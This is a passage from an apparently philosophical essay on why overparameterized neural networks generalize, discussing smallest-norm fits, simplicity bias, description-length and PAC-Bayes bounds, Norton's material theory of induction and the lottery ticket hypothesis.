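These results justify the conclusion that if, in the units used, the inputs have a few strong directions and very many weak ones, and the target is close to a linear function of the strong ones, then the smallest-norm fit probably has a squared error close to the lowest possible for a linear rule. This justification rests on the fit's likely error and does not assume that small weights are more likely to be true in general. It fits Norton's view that facts about a domain justify inductive inferences, and it is more precise than his examples because the theorem specifies which facts are needed and how the error grows when they hold only approximately.

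Sterkenburg and colleagues write that they know of no theorem that links the low norm of an individual function to good generalization the way classical theory links the capacity of a class to it. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem holds only for some distributions, while the classical guarantee holds for every distribution, so it is not a counterexample. But it shows that low norm can help explain a preference for a function, rather than just label it, when people know enough about the data.

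The condition on the covariance is easier to check in advance than the condition that the target is nearly linear. Researchers can estimate the covariance from unlabeled inputs, which are often plentiful. But they cannot use the training error to check whether the target is nearly linear, because the smallest-norm fit also has zero training error in Shamir's bad example. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem, like the classical guarantees, supports the method more directly than any one function it learns.

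### From linear models to networks

The theory has its clearest application to very wide networks. If such a network starts from suitable random weights w₀, its weights barely move during training, and its output is approximately

f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀),

where g(x) lists how much the output would change with a small change in each weight. This is a linear model with g(x) as its features. Researchers call it the neural tangent kernel regime. When the approximation holds, gradient descent on the squared error ends close to the perfect fit whose weights are nearest to w₀.

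Bartlett and colleagues note that the covariance of these features can have a suitably long tail of weak directions. But their theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the inputs have independent components along the covariance's directions, and the features in g(x) do not. They call the setting "somewhat unrealistic" and leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem. The 2021 survey goes further for two kinds of two-layer network in the linear regime, where the simple part is a low-degree polynomial in the original inputs and the remaining directions absorb the noise. However, wide two-layer networks behave essentially differently with smaller and perhaps more realistic starting weights.

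The result can fail with even one nonlinear step. Shamir considers a single artificial neuron, which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the function leaves positive sums unchanged and halves negative ones, and the targets are pure noise, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0. To fit a target of +1 the sum must be 1, but to fit −1 it must be −2. If one strong feature always equals 1, the smallest-norm fit averages these sums and gives that feature a weight of −0.5, so the neuron predicts about −0.25 for new inputs. More data do not remove this error, even though a neuron with zero weights would predict 0. For classification, however, Frei and colleagues proved in 2022 that some two-layer networks overfit benignly when the data come from two well-separated groups.

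The effect of batch size also suggests that real networks settle on a fit differently than linear regression does. In linear regression started at zero, batch size cannot affect which perfect fit training reaches. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports that smaller batches consistently gave lower test error in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with a difference of 1.61 percentage points between small and large batches. This is one preprint with modest benchmarks, but an account based only on the smallest norm gives no reason to expect any difference.

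Johannsen also describes the neural tangent kernel as highly idealized, because practical networks often change their internal features during training. This affects the justification as well as the mathematics. In the linear theory, the features are fixed before training, so people can examine their covariance without the labels. A network that learns its features shapes them to fit the training labels, including the noisy ones. People could still measure the covariance of the learned features after training, but they could not simply insert it into the theorem, which assumes that the features do not depend on the noise in the training targets.

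## The preference for simple functions

The theorem on smallest-norm fits covers only linear models, so it doesn't apply to networks that learn their own features. The leading explanation of why those networks predict well is that they tend to compute a function with a short description, out of all the functions that fit the training data. Experiments can show whether networks have this tendency. Justifying what a network has learned depends more on a separate question, which is whether a short description is a reason to expect low error.

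### Networks with random weights

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so choosing weights at random is different from choosing a function at random. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied the difference in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their network took seven yes-or-no features, which allow 128 inputs and 2^128 functions. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its complexity with a Lempel-Ziv compression method. Every function that random weights were likely to produce had low complexity. When they trained the network, its errors on new inputs increased with the complexity of the function it had to learn.

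Earlier researchers had no good way to vary the strength of the preference for simple functions, so some other property of the network could have explained its success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, solved this problem by using hyperbolic tangent units, for which the preference weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. They sampled 100 million random settings of the weights in networks with ten layers of 40 units to estimate how often each function occurs. They also trained networks from 1,000 random starting points until the networks fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks whose starting weights had a spread of 1 made significantly fewer errors than those with a spread of 8. When it was very complex, both predicted poorly. A learner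 that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training inputs perfectly did no better than chance.

The networks with a spread of 8 still had a strong preference for simple functions, the simplest of which were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and random weights are about as likely to produce a 20-bit function as a 100-bit one. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^−0.8K, the 100-bit functions are together about 65,000 times as probable as the 20-bit functions. Mingard and colleagues found that the two factors nearly cancelled with a spread of 1, but not with a spread of 8.

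Training then rules out the functions that do not fit the data. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues combined these probabilities with how often random weights produce different functions to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the predictions matched the main trends. They could not repeat this calculation for images, but networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also made more errors as the starting weights became more spread out. The advantage of networks with a stronger bias toward simple functions shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels.

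These experiments are good evidence that the preference exists and affects error, but they do not completely isolate simplicity. More spread-out weights also make a network's output more sensitive to small changes in the input, so a preference for smoothness could account for much of the result. The preference helped only when the target was simple. Mingard and colleagues accept that, averaged over all targets, their networks and the random learner perform equally badly, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

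### Whether real labels are simple

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi et al., 2023) argues that real tasks usually have simple labels. One of its tests uses a trained model to compress the labels of a data set. If a spam filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of 10,000 messages, a standard coding method can store the labels in about 1,520 bits for anyone who has the messages and the filter. If the filter itself compresses to 3,000 bits, the total is 4,520 bits instead of 10,000. Fewer than one in 2^5,000 of all possible labelings have such a short description. The paper reports large savings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular data sets it tested. It also proves that on a large enough data set with random labels, a model of limited size cannot predict even the training labels appreciably better than guessing.

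Convolutional networks, though designed for images, can also learn from tables. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of a table into an image, with one pixel for each feature, and trained the networks to predict outcomes such as flight delays. The networks predicted well, and a bound on their test error, calculated from their compressed size, was close to the actual error.

Language models have a similar preference. In one experiment, GPT-3 was tested on number sequences generated by short formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and the largest version of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than coin tosses would.

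This is strong evidence against treating all labelings as equally probable, but weaker evidence that the next data set will be simple. If networks cannot find the pattern in a data set, its labels will look incompressible by this test even if the true rule is short. People also tend to collect data where they already expect the features to predict the labels.

### Architecture or training algorithm

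If random weights tend to produce simple functions, gradient descent may contribute little to generalization. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by drawing random weights until a network fit its training data, and reported that the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Teney and colleagues, attributes this to the way the weights determine the function. They reproduced the result with a different loss but could not with an architecture that has no preference for simple functions.

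*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later experiments with apparently opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data perfectly predicted worse than trained networks, but they used only two classes and at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and found that, in many of their models, typical parameter settings with low training loss predicted at least as well as carefully trained networks.

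Pakman and colleagues therefore tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Their three networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each either +1 or −1. Drawing random weights until they fit 600 images would take far too long, so the researchers used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and moved more readily toward combinations of training and test accuracy that it had visited less often. From the corrections needed to even out the visits, they estimated how many weight settings have each combination. In general, the advantage of gradient descent over a random perfect fit shrank as the training set grew.

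This suggests that the architecture supplies most of the bias once there is enough data, at least in small networks with two-valued weights. It does not show that the same is true of large networks. Mingard and colleagues also think the architecture explains why networks generalize at all, but they expect that gradient descent helps networks learn useful features and so outperform other methods on large data sets.

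Suppose random weights fit all m training examples with probability p. Drawing weights until they fit takes about 1/p attempts on average, which is like choosing from a list of roughly 1/p functions. If the labels contain no noise, the error on new examples is probably at most about ln(1/p)/m. With 50,000 examples and p = 2^−5,000, this is 7 percent. For a learner that picks yes-or-no labelings at random, p is 2^−m and the limit is 69 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent error expected from guessing. The probability p therefore measures how well an architecture suits the data, and nobody can know it from the architecture alone. This reasoning applies to gradient descent only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like random drawing.

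Pakman and colleagues make the related point that whether good fits outnumber bad ones depends on the labels of new examples as well as on the network and its training set, because those labels determine which fits are good.

### A guarantee for short descriptions

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses a theorem to connect short descriptions to low error. Before seeing the data, someone chooses a prefix-free code, which gives each function its own string of bits such that no string is the beginning of another. Four functions could have the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. A function whose string has K bits gets the weight 2^−K, so these four get the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The weights in any prefix-free code add up to at most 1.

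For any one function fixed in advance, the probability that its true risk exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose each function is allowed a failure probability of δ × 2^−K. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

true risk ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for every function at once, including whichever one training produces.

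With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is the training error plus about 0.08 for a code of 1,000 bits. For a code of ten million bits, the added term is about 8, which makes the bound useless. The term falls below 1 only for codes shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

Like the guarantee for simple classes, this one does not assume that the truth is simple. It holds because few functions can have short codes. At most 2^K functions can have a code of exactly K bits.

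Fitting noise takes many bits, however. Suppose again that 10 percent of spam labels are unpredictably wrong. Recording which ones are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per message, so a filter that fits them all almost certainly needs a code of at least about 0.47m bits. The added term is then at least 0.40 however many messages there are, even if the filter's true risk is only 0.105. A sharper formula for functions without training errors still gives a limit of about 0.28 on the true risk. Wilson's claim that such bounds characterize benign overfitting therefore seems too strong when the labels are noisy. The bounds show that such a filter does better than guessing, but not that fitting the noise did almost no harm.

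### Bounds for large networks and language models

By the formula above, a network without training errors would have to be encoded in about 4,000 bits to get the 16.6 percent bound on CIFAR-10 that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues reported in 2022 and that Wilson cites. A network stored in the usual way takes far more bits than that.

Two ideas make such figures possible. The first is to train the network in a small subspace. Before training, the designer fixes the starting weights and a limited number of random directions, and training adjusts only how far the weights move along each direction. The code then records only the rounded distances. Wilson notes that such networks often perform nearly as well as networks trained without this restriction.

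The other idea is PAC-Bayes, which replaces the single learned function with a probability distribution Q over functions. If P is the distribution chosen before the data, the term K ln 2 becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over functions h drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

and the bound limits the average true risk of functions drawn from Q. (The exact formula also has a small extra term.) For example, suppose a network's code lists 100 distances of 10 bits each, but the last four bits of each distance make no difference to its training error. If Q chooses those bits at random, the divergence is that of a 600-bit code instead of a 1,000-bit code, and the added term falls from 0.083 to about 0.065.

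Researchers call a solution flat if small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss. Wilson argues that adding weights to a network increases the share of solutions that are flat. This would help explain the surprising finding that larger networks can compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. He considers the full explanation an open question.

Language models raise further difficulties because the tokens in a text depend on one another and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, has no upper limit. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025) that adapts the bounds to both conditions and gets useful guarantees for models with billions of weights. These bounds do not require training in a small subspace.

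A rough calculation shows why useful bounds are possible for such large models. OLMo3-7B has 7 billion weights and 6 trillion training tokens. If the tokens were independent and the loss always lay between 0 and 1, the bound would be only about 0.08 above the training loss, even with every weight stored in 16 bits and no compression. For a model trained on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per weight, the gap would be 0.53 at 16 bits per weight and 0.26 at 4 bits. Because the compute-optimal ratio stays constant as models grow, this gap shrinks only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. Wilson reports that recent bounds do become tighter with size, because larger models can be more compressible.

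These guarantees concern how well a model predicts the next token in new text from the same source as its training text. They don't limit how often the model's answers are false, because the source can contain falsehoods and people can ask questions unlike anything in it.

### The choice of language

As the "grue" example showed, the length of a description depends on the language. Wilson replies that, by the invariance theorem, description lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by no more than the length of a compiler, a program that translates one language into the other. He puts this at kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data.

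The reply works for the largest data sets but not for small ones. In the bound for 50,000 examples, an extra kilobyte (8,000 bits) raises the added term for a 1,000-bit function from 0.08 to 0.25. With 6 trillion examples, a kilobyte adds at most about 0.00002. The theorem also applies only to shortest descriptions in general-purpose languages, and no procedure can find the shortest description of every function. Researchers instead use the size of a file in a particular format, which can be much larger than the shortest description.

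Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction applies the preference for short descriptions to every possible program, giving shorter programs exponentially more weight. In a simplified version, a learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones. Each program that predicts the next digit is written in a prefix-free language and starts with a weight of 2^−length. The learner chooses the digit whose programs have the most total weight, then discards every program that predicted wrongly.

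If some program of K bits is always right, this learner makes at most K mistakes. The total weight starts at 1 or less, and each mistake removes at least half of what remains, so at most 2^−n is left after n mistakes. The correct program still has its weight of 2^−K, so n cannot exceed K. This guarantee does not need the i.i.d. assumption, but it weakens as K grows, and changing to another language can raise K by the length of a compiler. A one-kilobyte compiler can therefore allow 8,000 more mistakes. No computer can carry out the full method, because no procedure can determine in general whether a program will ever give an answer.

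Wilson and Mingard et al. both see a connection between this ideal and the behavior of neural networks. If they are right, networks would be good general-purpose learners of sequences and labelings that short programs can produce. But the connection gives no reason to expect that a short program can produce a given labeling.

### The missing theorem

As Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct it, the explanation identifies a preference for smooth or compressible functions that nobody designed, describes it as a preference for simplicity, and concludes that it is good for prediction. They object that the last step lacks support. Classical theory has a theorem that connects the capacity of a class of functions to the generalization gap. The new explanation relies instead on properties of single functions, and they know of no comparable theorem for description length or low norm.

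They think the name hides this difference. Belkin, for example, has called choosing the smoothest perfect fit "a very pure form of Occam's razor", which makes it look like a familiar principle of method. But almost any preference among functions could count as a preference for some kind of simplicity, so the name doesn't help justify this one. And since simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, anyone defending the preference must also explain why functions that are simple in one particular language should predict well.

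The description-length bound gives a better guarantee to a function with a shorter code, so it seems to be the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. They reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. In their view, the connection between simplicity and good prediction therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem, which they note Lotfi and colleagues make openly by appealing to how much structure real data has. Sterkenburg and colleagues also ask whether Wilson's theorem, as a version of structural risk minimization, describes a form of regularization instead.

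Wilson emphasizes that the bound holds even if the prior is badly wrong, although a prior that favors the wrong functions makes it loose. Anyone can calculate the bound for a trained network from its training error and file size.

Each side seems right about a different question. Someone who has calculated a low bound for a particular network doesn't need to assume that the world is simple. They have found a function that fits the data and has a short code, and finding one would have been very unlikely if its true risk were high. This is the same kind of evidence as a low training error in a small class, and it also requires i.i.d. examples and a code chosen before seeing the data. The contrast with classical theory is therefore smaller than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest, because structural risk minimization also gives a narrow margin only if an early subclass contains a function that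 fits well.

Their objection is stronger against the general explanation. The bound does not explain why photographs have labels that a compressible network can fit. For many networks, nobody has calculated a useful bound. Anyone who trusts such a network because "networks prefer simple functions" still needs a reason to think a simple function is right for the task.

### Simple worlds and simple data

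Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to provide that reason and endorse none. The most ambitious is to claim that the world is simple. They report that Chen (2025), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that this principle has no ultimate justification, but argues that people must adopt some basic principle to explain why induction works, and that this one is a good candidate.

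Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption that the world is simple hard to accept in so general a form. The success of machine learning might be evidence for the assumption, but then the assumption could not also explain that success without circularity. Even if Chen is right about physics, the laws that govern light do not give a short rule for telling cats from dogs by the colors of 1,024 pixels, and no law of nature determines which messages people regard as spam.

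A more modest proposal is that the data are simple because of how people produce them. Researchers decide what to measure, sort the world into categories and put their records into a standard form. For example, if they photograph objects that clearly belong to one of ten familiar kinds, they make it more likely that a fairly simple pattern connects the pixels to the labels. They do not have to know the pattern, and the network still has to find it from color values alone.

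This proposal explains why data sets might differ in general from random labelings, and researchers can investigate it by studying how people collect data. But it justifies predictions only about data produced in a similar way to the training data. A network that learned from carefully chosen photographs may later receive blurred or ambiguous ones that the collectors would have left out. The proposal also applies less well to text from the internet. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that people collect this text with very little selection, so any simple patterns in it come mostly from language itself.

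### Images, tables and shortcuts

The remaining option is to defend the preference one domain at a time, much as Norton's material theory of induction would recommend. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a detailed example from Batterman and Woodward, who argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) that deep networks succeed on images because real images have a special statistical structure that such networks are good at finding.

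Part of this structure consists of higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels at once. Suppose each of three pixels is black half the time, and the third is black exactly when the other two match. Any two of the pixels are then statistically independent, so someone who studied only pairs would find no pattern, even though any two pixels together determine the third. Real images contain less extreme versions of this. For example, the edge of an object affects many pixels along a line.

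The other part is power-law scaling, in which a quantity changes by the same factor whenever the scale doubles. For example, if the strength of a pattern is proportional to 1/f², where f is how finely the pattern varies across the image, doubling f always divides the strength by four, so no single scale is special. Networks with many layers seem well suited to such data because they can combine small patterns into larger ones.

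Batterman and Woodward hold that facts about the world produce these statistics, and that the data sets inherit them. This is a better candidate for a justification than the claim that the world is simple, because people can measure the statistics of images. But a power law alone does not guarantee that a model that fits its training data perfectly will predict well. In the linear regression theorem, for example, variances that fall as 1/k² make overfitting harmful when the covariance is fixed. The account therefore also needs an argument that these statistics lead to low error for a particular kind of network. Sterkenburg and colleagues also doubt that Batterman and Woodward would describe this structure as simplicity. If they would not, their account supports some networks' predictions about images without supporting a preference for simple functions.

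Evidence from other domains also counts against a general preference for simple functions. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney et al., 2025) argues that the preference comes from the ReLU, a common unit that replaces negative sums with zero. Teney and colleagues found that networks with this unit were nearly optimal for classifying images but not for other tasks, such as learning from tables.

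This is compatible with the finding of Goldblum and colleagues that image networks, which prefer simple functions, can learn to predict well on tables of data, because a network can predict well even if another predicts better. Their result supports simplicity as a reasonable default when people know little about a domain. The work of Teney and colleagues suggests that people who know more can often improve on that default.

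Simplicity can also be a warning sign. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a long-standing problem probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. If most of the spam in a collection came from one company, for example, a filter could learn to recognize that company's address. This very short rule would do well on held-out messages from the same collection but miss most other spam. The description-length bound would not cover those failures, because it assumes that new messages come from the same source as the training data. The article proposes training a deliberately small network to detect such shortcuts, since a hard problem that even a small network can solve probably contains one.

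## Lottery tickets and facts about the domain

Spelda and Stritecky reject simplicity as a general principle, but they think what some networks learn can be justified through pruning, which means removing some of a network's weights. They argue that the training data determine which weights to remove, so the result depends on facts about the domain, as Norton's material theory of induction requires, rather than on a general preference for simplicity.

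Spelda and Stritecky borrow Norton's idea of inductive risk, the risk that an inference from evidence goes wrong. Someone who picks a standard image network for a new collection of photographs relies on the general pattern that such networks have worked elsewhere. The risk lies in the general architecture, where it is hard to assess. Pruning adapts the architecture to one set of data, and they say this moves the risk to facts found in that data. They call this the localization of inductive risk, and their main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis.

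### Finding a winning ticket

Engineers have long been able to remove 90 percent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. But if they train such a sparse network from scratch, it usually does worse than the full one. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a full network with random starting weights nevertheless contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone, from the same starting weights, to at least the same test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

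They look for winning tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the remaining weights that are closest to zero, typically 20 percent of them, by fixing them at zero.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as sparse as desired.

A mask lists the weights that survive pruning. Suppose a tiny network starts with the weights (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.4) and training changes them to (0.9, −0.05, 0.6, 1.2, −0.7). The second weight is now closest to zero, so pruning removes it, and the next round starts from the other weights' original values, (0.3, 0, 0.5, 0.1, −0.4). The fourth weight survives although it was closest to zero at the start. The mask therefore adds information from the end of training to the next round's starting point.

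Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21 percent of the weights, and fifteen leave about 3.5 percent. Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, using the MNIST digits. With 13.5 percent of its weights, the network's accuracy on test images was over 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Its accuracy fell back to the full network's level when 3.6 percent of the weights, fewer than 10,000, remained.

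As a control, they kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. These networks had the same connections as the winning tickets, but their accuracy dropped below the full network's when 21.1 percent of the weights remained, compared with 2.9 percent for the tickets. The two kinds of network were equally sparse, and both fitted all the training images as long as at least 5 percent of the weights remained, so neither sparsity nor training error explains the difference.

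Three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 gained more accuracy from pruning, between 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points at best. For two of them, moderate pruning kept or improved accuracy even with new starting weights, so the mask alone seems to help at that level. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than the others do, so the original starting weights are not good simply because they are already close to their final values.

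Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that new starting weights also work if they keep the signs of the old ones. They also found masks that, when applied to a network with untrained random weights, gave 86 percent accuracy on MNIST and 41 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 percent for guessing. This supports part of Spelda and Stritecky's claim, since the choice of which connections to keep can evidently encode much of what a network would otherwise learn by adjusting its weights.

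### Larger networks and rewinding

Replications soon limited the hypothesis. Zhuang Liu and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of the weights of VGG-19, a large image network, and still matched its accuracy after giving the rest new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this result but found that the starting weights matter when pruning goes further, down to 1.5 percent of the weights. A more serious problem, as Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) report in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, was that Liu's group and another one found no advantage over randomly chosen connections in larger networks. Their own tests, with accuracies in percent, confirmed the problem:

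| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Pruned, original start | Pruned, new random start | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, warm-up | 8.6 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| VGG-16, warm-up | 1.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-20, standard | 16.8 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, standard | 1.5 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

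In warm-up, the size of the training steps rises gradually from zero. Without it, the original starting weights of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were no better than new random ones. The same was true of two networks trained on ImageNet.

Frankle and colleagues solved this by rewinding the surviving weights to the values they had after a short period of training, instead of to their starting values. This period was 0.8 percent of the full training for ResNet-20 and 5.5 percent for the ImageNet network ResNet-50. The pruned networks could then match the full ones. Since the rewound weights are no longer random, they call such networks "matching" instead of "winning".

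"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" investigates why rewinding helps by making two copies of a partly trained network and training both to the end, with the data in different random orders. It then tests networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two final sets of weights, such as the one halfway between them. If the error rises by less than 2 percentage points everywhere on this line, the two trained networks are linearly mode connected, and the network they were copied from is stable.

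A small example shows why the error might rise. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, since both return the input unchanged. But the setting halfway between them, (0, 0), returns zero for every input, so the two settings are not linearly connected.

In the larger networks, copies made at the start of training ended up so far apart that networks interpolated between them did no better than guessing. ResNet-20 became stable after 3 percent of its training and ResNet-50 after 20 percent. Heavily pruned networks matched the full ones only if they were stable, and as they were rewound to later points in training, they became stable and began to match the full networks at about the same point. Pruned versions of ResNet-50 became stable when rewound to the fifth pass through the data, while the full network was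 not stable until the eighteenth. These results do not fit the account in *Model Merging* (2026), which describes the condition as stability of the full network.

### When a round of pruning succeeds

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) study what information a mask carries about where good weights lie. They start from a trained network and consider the set of all weight settings that are linearly connected to it and have about the same test error or less. Pruning restricts the search to settings in which certain weights are zero. They hypothesize that a round of pruning finds another matching network if and only if this restricted space still contains part of the connected set.

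For example, suppose a filter has two weights and predicts well whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The good settings form a line. Removing w₂ sets it to zero, but the line still includes (1, 0), so pruning can succeed. If the filter instead predicts well only near (−1, 2), removing either weight leaves no good setting.

Paul and colleagues found the expected pattern in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At high sparsity, successive pruned networks were linearly connected if and only if they matched the full network's accuracy. The restricted space must contain a good setting of the weights, and training must also find it. To test whether training could find it, they moved the rewound weights in a random direction by the same distance that pruning moves them. Whenever pruning succeeded, training from the moved weights also returned to the same connected region.

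They also explain why people cannot remove nearly all the weights at once. Let R be the distance that pruning moves the trained weights, and let rᵢ be how far the weights can move in direction i before the error exceeds the permitted limit. If the error surface is shaped like a bowl and the pruning is random, the largest share of weights that one round can remove is roughly the average of

rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + R²)

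over all directions. If half the directions have an rᵢ of 3R and the other half an rᵢ of R/3, the limit is 50 percent. If all of them have an rᵢ of R/3, it is 10 percent. Networks become more sensitive as they get sparser, so the limit falls from round to round. Removing the smallest weights does slightly better than the formula predicts, because those weights tend to lie along the less sensitive directions.

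These experiments give the hypothesis a much clearer mechanism, but mostly for image classifiers of moderate size. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis as well supported, but lists efficiency and scalability as open problems and notes that researchers have no agreed experimental setting. In 2026, Johannsen reported that networks with 10 percent of their original weights came within 1.15 percentage points of the full model after retraining from their original initial weights. This is a good result for such a sparse network, but Frankle and colleagues counted a network as matching the full model only if it lost less than 0.2 points.

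### Norton's no-go theorem

Spelda and Stritecky connect pruning to philosophy through a theorem that Norton proved in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (2018). The theorem concerns the old hope for a complete logic of induction, a set of rules for calculating, without outside judgments, how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis.

Norton assumes that such a logic can use only the deductive relations among propositions, namely which ones entail or contradict others. He proves that the strength of support then depends only on how many basic possibilities each combination of propositions covers. Under the classical definition of probability, for example, B supports A to degree 0.8 if A covers eight of the ten possibilities that B allows.

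He also assumes that the strengths converge as people divide the possibilities more finely. If a dart lands at random on a square board with the largest possible circle drawn inside it, the true probability that it lands in the circle is about 0.785. With ten equal possibilities, the best approximation is 8 out of 10, and with a hundred it is 79 out of 100. Finer divisions bring the approximation closer to the true value.

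The logic provides no way to distinguish useful divisions from misleading ones. Suppose the basic possibilities are that a message is spam and that it is not. They have equal support because their deductive relations are identical. If someone divides spam into 99 kinds, "spam" covers 99 of the 100 possibilities. If someone instead divides genuine mail into 99 kinds, "spam" covers only one. The support for "spam" can settle on the same value in both cases only if the logic gives 99 of 100 possibilities the same support as 1 of 100.

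Norton also assumes that small differences in the counts stop mattering when the counts are large. He then proves that every strength of support must converge to the same value. Such a logic is useless because it supports a contradiction as strongly as a certainty. He concludes that any useful logic of induction needs "external inductive content", such as a judgment that one way of dividing the possibilities is the right one. This judgment also needs support. If people calculate that support with the same logic and merge the two calculations, the theorem applies to the merged calculation.

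Freely chosen prior probabilities don't avoid the problem. They keep the strengths from all being equal, but for any fixed body of evidence, some choice of priors makes the better-supported hypothesis arbitrarily improbable.

### From Norton's theorem to trained networks

Spelda and Stritecky argue that empirical risk minimization faces a similar problem, which they call "No-Go-ERM", in overparameterized networks. They treat a bound on the gap between training error and true risk as a measure of how strongly the training data support the learned function. For large networks, bounds based on VC dimension are too loose to be informative. Some bounds based on the size of the weights grow as data accumulate, so the strength of support does not settle on a value. Imposing a single arbitrary limit for every amount of data would make the support the same whatever the evidence, which is the kind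 of triviality Norton describes.

They acknowledge that Norton's problem comes from dividing possibilities, while theirs comes from adding data. But they think the same remedy works, which is to bring in something from outside the method. They propose a preference for networks that contain a winning ticket for the data at hand. They require only local stability, not a guarantee for every distribution. Local stability means that training error is close to true risk for the matching subnetworks found on this particular data. They use Paul and colleagues' condition to say when pruning finds such subnetworks.

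The comparison helps show that a learning method needs assumptions, but Norton's theorem does not prove anything about neural networks. For a network of fixed size, the VC bound approaches zero as data accumulate, but too slowly to be useful. A growing bound shows that the bound itself is uninformative, not that learning is unstable. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the test error fell while the bounds grew. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite a proof that some problems are learnable without uniform convergence, so the absence of uniform convergence cannot by itself leave a method without support.

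The theorem also doesn't favor winning tickets over simplicity. One of Norton's examples of external content is Solomonoff's preference for short programs, which blocks the no-go result as well as winning tickets do, although it still needs a justification. Spelda and Stritecky reply that simplicity could help only by restoring uniform convergence for every distribution. But the description-length bound gives a guarantee for a function with a short code even when there is no useful guarantee for the whole class of functions.

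### What the test error contributes

PhilArchive listed no citations of Spelda and Stritecky's paper in early 2025, so the objections here rest on the paper's own definitions and the experiments it cites. The most serious objection is that local stability does not predict that a pruned network will do well on new examples, because people have to measure how well it does before they can say whether local stability holds. Paul and colleagues define a matching subnetwork as one whose test error is about as low as the full network's, and they define linear connectivity by test error too.

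Suppose a full spam filter misclassifies 5 percent of 10,000 held-out messages and its pruned version misclassifies 5.1 percent. The pruned filter's error rate is a good reason to trust it on similar messages, but it would be just as good a reason if another procedure had produced the filter. The full filter's error rate was also the same kind of reason to trust the full filter before pruning.

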